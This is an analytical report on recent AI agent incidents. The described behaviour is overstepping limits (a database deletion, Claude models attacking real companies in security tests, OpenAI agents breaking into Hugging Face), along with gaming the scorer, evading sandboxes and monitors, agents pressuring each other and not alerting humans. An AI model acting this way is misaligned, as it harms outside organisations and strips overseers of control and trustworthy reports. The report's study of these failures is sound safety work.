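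The follow-up experiment is more useful for judging the PocketOS case because it changed the harness but kept the same models and simulated tools. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the average for eight models from about 14 percent safe to about 45 percent. In another version, a second copy of the same model used a plain summary of the situation to review each action before it ran. This raised the average to about 69 percent, with little loss of helpfulness compared with the guidelines alone. Instructions can thus greatly change an agent's behaviour without changing its access, but these left many failures, and Crane's agent deleted the database despite also having written safety rules.

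All nine models are old as of December 2026, and developers now train against this behaviour directly. OpenAI listed avoiding data-destructive actions as a training target for GPT-5.3-Codex in February. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compared several models on destructive actions. According to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, failures on a test involving live systems fell from 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview. In another test, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's output. Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, acted destructively in 40 to 48 percent of those cases, and Mythos Preview in 18 to 25 percent. These tests and the 2025 study differ too much for their scores to be compared, but within each one the choice of model made a large difference.

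Progress has not been steady. Anthropic wrote in June that the newer Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, a category that includes deleting data. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects user-reported cases from July in which Sol wiped nearly every file on one person's computer and destroyed another's live database. In every case Vaughan found, the user had given the agent full access with no sandbox. This is good evidence that sandboxes help, though nobody counted how many people were running the agent with and without one.

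### How far this was from a catastrophe

PocketOS lost its data for a weekend, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Crane gives no dollar figure for the loss. If it was $100,000, more than 10,000 similar companies would have had to suffer the same loss at once to pass California's $1 billion threshold.

The token gave access to only one Railway customer's account. If it had controlled every customer's storage, the same mistake could have affected thousands of businesses at once.

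The value of each system matters as much as the number of systems. A rental clerk without a booking record can check a confirmation email and hand over the keys, but a nurse without medication records has no easy substitute. The agent's command to delete the volume could look almost identical in both cases, because it contains an identification number and nothing about the people who depend on the data.

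The loss was also mostly reversible. Railway still held a copy that the agent couldn't reach, and the bookings were restored from it. Customers of other services have been less lucky. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season and months of work.

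Even a good safeguard covers only some actions. After the PocketOS incident, a Railway user called docrocket-mad asked for the same kind of data recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres*. A command inside the database had deleted this user's data but left the volume in place, so the delay on deleting volumes didn't help. Someone replied that without backups, Railway could do nothing.

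Restoring data also does not undo what happened while it was missing. The rental firms got their bookings back, but only after Saturday's customers had arrived while the records were missing. Being able to restore a system limits harm only if people can do it before the outage causes serious damage, which might happen within days at a rental firm and within minutes at an emergency call centre. Some actions, such as publishing a secret or releasing a pathogen, cannot be reversed at all.

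People also have to notice the problem while they still have a good copy. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. If the agent had instead altered a few bookings a day for three months, the recent backups would have contained the wrong bookings too.

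## Claude models left connected to the internet by mistake

In four incidents, Claude models taking security tests got into the computer systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026 and the fourth in September, and changed its view of the cause in between. It also did something close to rerunning them to find out how often the models would act the same way. Nobody did this for the PocketOS incident, in which an agent deleted a database.

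All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can attack computers. The model reads an invented story and has to break into a particular computer to find a hidden item called the flag. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises, and Anthropic ran them on its models. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also included no limits on where to look for the flag. As is standard in these tests, Anthropic had left off the filters that normally stop customers from using Claude for attacks, but the models still had their safety training.

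Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found the first three incidents. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By the end of July it had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a batch that the search had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

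### Seven runs against real systems

The four incidents involved seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise. In the one Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent most of its time failing to find the flag on the machine it had been given. It then discovered a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. It wrote in its reasoning that the website was real and the accounts belonged to real users, but it continued. It downloaded user records, read private data and deleted an account. In the other three runs, the model attacked the same company.

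Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet after about 30 actions and soon decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early on, it wrote that publishing it to the real registry would be a real attack and not okay, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. It spent most of its nearly 1,900 actions trying to open an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages to check them for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the live database of the company that owned the system.

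An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for the target elsewhere, ran tests to check whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then mistook other machines on the network for targets meant for other contestants and broke into one organisation's systems. More than 400 actions later, it wrote that it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

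The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS agent. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for giving up didn't work because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it got into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than the other three, largely because the model kept trying to quit. A working exit command might have prevented the incident even with the same model and open connection.

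### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models to attack something and wrongly told them that nothing real was within reach. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a target could look real without being real. Anthropic also saw a hopeful pattern, since only the newest of the three models stopped, but it warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

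Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew much of that explanation. The company now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It still calls the configuration error the proximate cause, but it also blames the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness is a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

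These explanations lead to different predictions about the effect of better information. It should stop a model that attacks a real company only because its instructions misled it, but it will do much less to stop one that interprets all information in favour of continuing.

Anthropic tested this by resampling. Researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen action, changed something the model had just read, and had the model continue many times. Another model then judged whether the harmful action still happened in each continuation. The task and the tools stayed the same, so any difference came from the edit or from chance.

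For Mythos 5, the researchers chose a point just before the model committed to publishing the package and added technical details suggesting that the systems were real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead hardly changed from about 45 percent. In one continuation, it wrote that this looked like either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

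One edit did work, a line of output stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line present, the model never took its original route, although in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This is somewhat reassuring, since the model avoided a target it had been told was real. But few real systems carry a notice saying that they aren't part of an exercise. An agent that makes a mistake outside a laboratory will usually have only the weaker kind of evidence, which made no difference to Mythos 5.

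A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task also worked, but not for long. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of continuations when the reminder was the last thing in the text, but in 40 percent when three of the model's own turns came after it. These runs went on for hundreds or thousands of actions, so an instruction at the start would have been far more than three turns back.

### How strong the case for bias is

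The most striking figures in the September assessment are weaker evidence of bias than they look. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and they judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1 percent of the time. Anthropic treats the gap as a sign of bias. However, the fresh copies had not read the false assurance that there was no internet, and researchers asked them directly whether the system was real, which nobody did during the incident. A model that has been told there is no internet can reasonably give less weight to signs of a real system. The resampling is better evidence because it left that assurance in place.

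The model's answers to later questions also suggest something worse than an honest mistake. When it admitted that its actions might do real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56 percent of these cases, and it stopped or scaled down in only 7 percent. It acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, and 13 percent of the time otherwise. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found only weak hints of doubts that the model hadn't written down.

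The question of whether Mythos 5 "really" believed it was in a simulation may have no answer, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Either way, the resampling results show which facts changed the model's actions and which didn't.

Opus 4.7 responded to different facts. It had already written that the company was real, so a record showing that the business was years old made little difference. It acted against the company in about 67 percent of continuations with the record and 69 percent without it. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 percent, and nearly all of those continuations only read data. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model seems to have assumed it had permission because the company was reachable and had the right name. When researchers asked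 who had granted that permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. It questioned ownership or permission on its own in only 1.5 percent of re-runs.

In July, Anthropic had been encouraged that the internal research model stopped after recognising that the company was real. Researchers later restarted the model from that point and let it continue for up to ten actions. It backed off in only 5.5 percent of the continuations, so the original stop may have been luck.

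Ten actions is a short window, though, and the model might have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, the chance of stopping within a hundred would be:

1 − (1 − 0.055)^10 ≈ 0.43

If a model's decisions were closely linked instead, one that didn't stop at first might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which possibility is closer to the truth. In either case, the model would have had more time to do damage.

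In another version of the experiment, the instructions allowed the same model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When restarted from the point where it first found its target missing, the model gave up within four turns every time. This result doesn't support either side of the argument especially well, because giving the model an honest way to fail prevented the harm without changing its training or closing its connection.

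All of these experiments are Anthropic's own, and the company has an obvious interest in the results. It did publish the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check that case, and its second explanation is less flattering to its products than its first. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is separate from that investigation. It was based only on Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic could veto its publication, though the company asked for only minor changes.

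### Other models in the same position

Resampling one model shows what that model responds to. To compare models, Anthropic gave several of them the same problem, in two ways.

First, it placed nine models at the same decision points in the original transcripts. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23 percent of samples, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent, and Opus 5 in all of them. The order was different at the point where the internal model had started targeting its neighbours. Opus 5 almost never held back there, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85 percent of the time. Each model was in the odd position of continuing another model's work for a single turn, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

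For the second method, Anthropic built new simulated exercises with no solution inside the permitted area. A language model acting as an automated auditor ran them and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. A separate set of ordinary programming tasks could not be completed without testing or crossing the boundary of a sandbox.

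| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 does far worse than the others in the security exercise. Anthropic also describes it as the most likely to leave its sandbox, but the company's chart puts Sonnet 4.6 higher. The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, do much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But Opus 4.7, which attacked a company it had called real, does better than either of them in the security exercise. The figures don't support the simple pattern Anthropic hoped for in July, in which more advanced models behave better.

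The absolute rates are even less reliable than the order. The auditor was searching for bad behavior, so a fixed test would probably give lower rates. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. Some of the messages the auditor wrote while posing as humans read as though a language model had written them. A model that behaves badly in an obvious simulation might behave well in the real world, but the original Mythos 5 incident is a reason not to count on it.

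Anthropic also doesn't know how often real work puts a model in such a position. Its first search found harmful behaviour in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Many of those runs may never have reached the internet, and the search missed some that did, so this isn't a reliable rate. It is still consistent with the 82 percent figure, because a model can be harmless in nearly every run and do harm in most of the few where the task is impossible and a way out is open.

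Training explains some of the difference between models. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on a small set of impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The second was trained without those tasks and also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained an unfinished Mythos 5 further with more tasks of this kind. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released version.

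This is among the best evidence that behaviour can change while access stays the same, because the two models came from a common starting point. It also gives reason to doubt that the market will reward caution, since the less careful version was more pleasant to use. Anthropic learned of the consequences only after another company's incident prompted a review.

### Cheating rates on the same tasks

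Anthropic's tests compare only its own models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of 20 models from several developers. The test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

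OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports some of the rates in between, including 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7. The developer's name isn't a reliable guide to how often a model cheats. Among Google's other models, Gray Swan recorded 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

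The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest on the same scenarios, so a company that gave both models the same job and permissions could expect very different results. But deleting a colleague's file is not much like breaking into a stranger's database, and a model that often deletes files may seldom break into databases. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a few in which a generally honest model does badly. The scores are good evidence that behaviour varies between models, but much weaker evidence about which model would cause a serious incident.

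### What isolation would have prevented

Anthropic believes, surely correctly, that none of its four incidents would have happened if Irregular's environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. A closed connection would have contained Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 equally well, and nobody would have needed to know which was more dangerous. People who think the danger lies in access can fairly say that this one setting would have done more to prevent the incidents than all the models' training.

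The people running the tests thought the models had no internet connection. The connection was open in January, but they did not find out until July. During that time, often only the models' own behaviour protected other people's computers. Anthropic admits that nobody had properly checked the routes to the internet before the tests or watched the logs during them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests of Mythos 5, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments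 must prevent harm however the models behave, and that alignment failures had also contributed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better. Their training may have improved, or the models may have been quicker to notice that they were in a test.

Monitoring is another barrier that can depend on the model's behaviour. Anthropic ran its existing safeguards over the first three incidents and found that the filters on its released models would have blocked all three, probably at the very start, because the task was openly an attack. On the worst incident, one of its internal monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor, itself a language model, to classify everything as simulated. With that reasoning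 removed, the monitor flagged about half. In the formula for harmful events, the same reasoning raised both the probability of a harmful action and the probability that the barrier would miss it.

The evidence doesn't suggest that the models wanted to harm anyone. Anthropic found no sign that they had a goal beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. The models had been instructed to break into something, whereas the agent in the PocketOS incident had an ordinary programming task. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for an attack. The sandbox results give some reason to doubt this, because several models tried to cross the boundary during ordinary programming tasks.

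The harm was far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. The largest known loss of data was several hundred rows from one company's database, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The models mostly got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, which the organisations could have fixed. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package, which did not require identifying a language model as its author.

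The package is still the part of these incidents whose harm could most easily have spread. Deleting one volume harms the customers of one company, but anyone can install a public package. Mythos 5 published it to reach a single fictional company, and it reached 15 real systems within an hour. If Anthropic is right, all of them belonged to security companies that had installed the package to inspect it.

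## OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing made their own connection to the internet and used it to break into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The connection was already open in Anthropic's four incidents, so this case is a harder test of the view that the danger comes from whoever grants the access.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which they examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates they could cover and could redact anything it had not made public.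 They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, and write that they cannot rule out that it misled them.

### What OpenAI allowed and what it withheld

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well an agent can attack software. Each task gives the agent a program with a particular weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a flag. Under the instructions, agents could use only that weakness and would fail if they used another.

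Each agent had a sandboxed computer with a shell and could install software from an internal package service. All the agents shared this service, which had its own internet connection for fetching packages. OpenAI had left out several safeguards that it applies to its customers' agents, including filters against cyberattacks and a second model that reviews risky actions. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI security at Meta, called OpenAI's testing "totally normal" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*.

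OpenAI meant to withhold the internet and any contact between agents. The agents got past both limits.

Tens of thousands of agents ran in the July tests. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to join the attack. Roughly 95 percent of those involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers. OpenAI may have launched more agents on the research model, so its larger share doesn't show that it was more prone to join.

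### From the June warning to the break-in

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | One team noticed, but the leaders who later handled the July outage did not grasp what was happening |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package service during a test | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
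| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Rebuilt it with tighter limits and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, started a new message board and found Hugging Face credentials | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and disclosed the break-in |

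On 27 June, staff investigating the alert traced it to an ExploitGym test. They found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The break-in two weeks later began with credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also copied private code and some private data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later, without knowing who was responsible.

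OpenAI also didn't know at first that its agents were responsible for the break-in. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off an alert, and investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. If the agents hadn't attacked OpenAI's systems, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

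### An attack that could not raise the score

The transcripts show that most of the agents already had a way to get the answers to their test, although early news reports said they broke in to steal them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours.

The agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they did not simply submit them. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI's version did not have, and that search led to the break-in. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did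 not have time to check these results carefully.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part, and one held back from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it.

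Agents were also quick to follow one another. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. According to OpenAI, one agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead.

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the system "was asked to do something, and it did it". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Later evidence also counts against Woodward's description. Some agents departed from their instructions to run experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other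 agents.

### Impossible tasks and persistent models

OpenAI blames the break-in on a combination of training, persistence and tasks that may have had no solution. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for solutions that nobody intended. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and got a high reward. Such cheating became more common as the research model was trained.

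The research model also rarely gave up. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to explore its sandbox and find the message board. Many agents had good reason to give up, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The difference in how often a task came up is therefore:

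(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This figure doesn't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of time, because an agent with a hard task has hours or days to come across the board, much longer than one that finishes an easy task early.

A task that no model has solved may also still be solvable. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40 percent of its programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, which is more than the 22 percent that OpenAI's models had never solved. If both figures are right, models had produced correct flags for some tasks that had no legitimate solution, and a scorer that checked only the flag would have accepted them.

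The account of training comes only from OpenAI, because the outside investigators agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose. OpenAI's own timeline shows similar behaviour on much more ordinary work, although the break-in as a whole may have been "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", as OpenAI calls the incident. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet that referred to files it couldn't open, and it tried unsuccessfully to get internet access through the package service. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left the first message on the board. Neither agent had a hacking task, and agents doing office work will often find that files are missing.

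### The same models under customer safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym breaks into infrastructure it should leave alone. OpenAI reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the harness and the standing instructions, or system prompt, that customers get. In OpenAI's coding product, these encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

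This result supports both sides of the argument. OpenAI's staff chose to run the agents without the customer setup, and they could have changed that without retraining the model. But a system prompt doesn't remove any tools or credentials, so the improvement came at least partly from the model behaving differently. OpenAI's figure combines the effects of the prompt and the harness, which may impose limits of its own. The experiments were also preliminary, and "can drop" may describe the best result rather than a typical one.

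With so many agents, making each one a hundred times less likely to join the attack might still leave a serious risk. About 7 of the 700 attackers would still have joined, though the number could be higher or lower because the agents influenced one another. A group that small might never have built a working message board, but it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face credentials and share them with the rest.

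OpenAI also tested its other safeguards on records of the incident. It found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, and that the monitoring system OpenAI now uses, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Staff would still have had to act on those alerts, and the staff who received one on 27 June let the test continue.

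### Whether people caused it

In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, blames the failure on people who rewarded success at an objective, relaxed the normal controls and underestimated the model. He compares the agents to a dog that goes to the park to fetch a ball because somebody left the garden gate open.

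Several human decisions seem to have been necessary for the break-in. Saxe thinks OpenAI should have cut its test environment off from all other networks, and the agents could hardly have reached Hugging Face if it had. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents' access to the package service was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI has since removed the service from that environment. Stopping the test in June might also have helped, though that is less certain because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests launched on or after 7 July.

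The comparison with an open gate fits only part of what happened. The agents mostly exchanged messages using the permissions they needed to install software, so OpenAI had unintentionally allowed them to communicate. But OpenAI had not given them open access to the internet, and Hugging Face had not let them into its systems. The Hugging Face users who carelessly exposed their credentials had not given anyone permission to use them.

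OpenAI had also tightened the agents' permissions a few days earlier. After the outage on 4 July, it removed the credential that the agents shared, blocked the way they had gained administrator access and restricted the requests they could make to the package service. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had regained internet access by the early hours of 8 July. This is the case's best evidence that tighter permissions were not enough, although complete isolation probably would have been.

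Least privilege depends on engineers knowing what an agent can reach. Engineers knew this about these agents only at the start, because the agents kept gaining access as they worked. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, suggests that each time an agent gains a new ability during a long task, people should reconsider which tools it can use and whether it should continue.

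Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, written before the August reports, blamed the company more than Buckley did. Newport argued that the harness had "dutifully" tried to carry out the model's odd plan. He blamed OpenAI's sloppiness and saw nothing fundamentally surprising, since these systems exist to get around restrictions and break into servers. The spreadsheet agent in May is hard to explain that way. Newport also said companies need to be careful because language models are unpredictable, which is itself a claim about the models' behaviour.

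People can be responsible for how a model behaves as well as for what it can access. The Stack relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". If that is correct, training a model that behaved this way was one of the human errors. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that AI companies are responsible for what their models do and that they do not fully control them. The July events support both claims.

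### How near it came to a catastrophe

The known damage was small, nowhere near 50 deaths or a billion dollars. In July, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company had found no evidence of changes to its public models or to the software it distributes. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

On 13 July agents altered a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed a change to the company's source code. The proposal was a draft and never became part of a release. A harmful change to software that many developers use could have spread far beyond Hugging Face. Hobbhahn thinks OpenAI was lucky that the agents attacked another AI company and not ordinary people.

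Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, draws a far more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, starting from the cheating that AI agents were known for six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is her personal view, not a finding of the investigation.

On 30 August, after readers asked how a takeover could be so close, Cotra added an explanation. She is comparing how many agents work together, how ambitious their unwanted goals are, how long they pursue them and how much they deceive. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She expects the best agents to be capable of this within about six months, by early 2027. They might then weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer models into the operation. As the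 company handed over more of its work, the agents could come to control it. By then governments and armies might depend on the company's systems.

Cotra's 50 percent is therefore not a probability of takeover, and there is no agreed scale for checking it. Her scenario also has several steps left. If there were five and each had an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening would be about 3 percent. If each had a 90 percent chance, it would be 59 percent. The incident gives very little information about whether the chance at each step is closer to even or to 90 percent, especially for the later steps.

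On 19 July, agents running on a different research model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the package service, so the access outlasted the agents that had first obtained it. Agents also read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring software. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to disable the monitoring, and an alert from that software led to the agents' discovery.

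Other evidence suggests that a takeover was still a long way off. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found no plan to keep operating after it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, for reasons nobody has explained, and the attack soon faded. The agents falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, but these looked like small trials meant to fool the automatic scorer. Cotra accepts that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people. She worries that later agents will try harder, and that this may be the last clear warning.

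*'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly says that incidents like this one have done no significant damage but that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is good evidence that the behaviour recurs, but it doesn't show how quickly the incidents are getting worse.

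One reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI didn't disconnect the test machines from the internet, which would very probably have protected Hugging Face. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Cotra's scenario takes place inside the AI company, where agents write code and run experiments on systems they have permission to use. Even if the company isolated its tests completely, it would still depend on how those agents behave.

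## Attackers who run or hijack an agent

When criminals and spies use agents, a person intends the harm, whereas OpenAI never asked its agents to break into Hugging Face. Some attackers run an agent against a target, and others hijack an agent that the victim already trusts.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

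People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. As in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, the model had the task but not its real purpose, which the attackers had lied about. The model often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check what it reported.

Outsiders could verify very little of this because Anthropic held the logs and did not name the victims. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, says some researchers urged caution because independent validation was limited, but it doesn't name them. The disclosure embarrassed Anthropic, but it also served the company's interests by advertising a powerful model and a company watchful enough to catch the people misusing it.

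The 80 to 90 percent figure would be hard to interpret even if every log were public. If people make 20 decisions in a campaign and the agent takes 180 actions, the agent's share is 90 percent. If a less efficient agent needed 1,800 actions to get the same result, its share would rise to about 99 percent. A more useful measure would be how many skilled people the group would have needed without the model, which can't be worked out from a percentage of operations.

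### Better evidence from 2026

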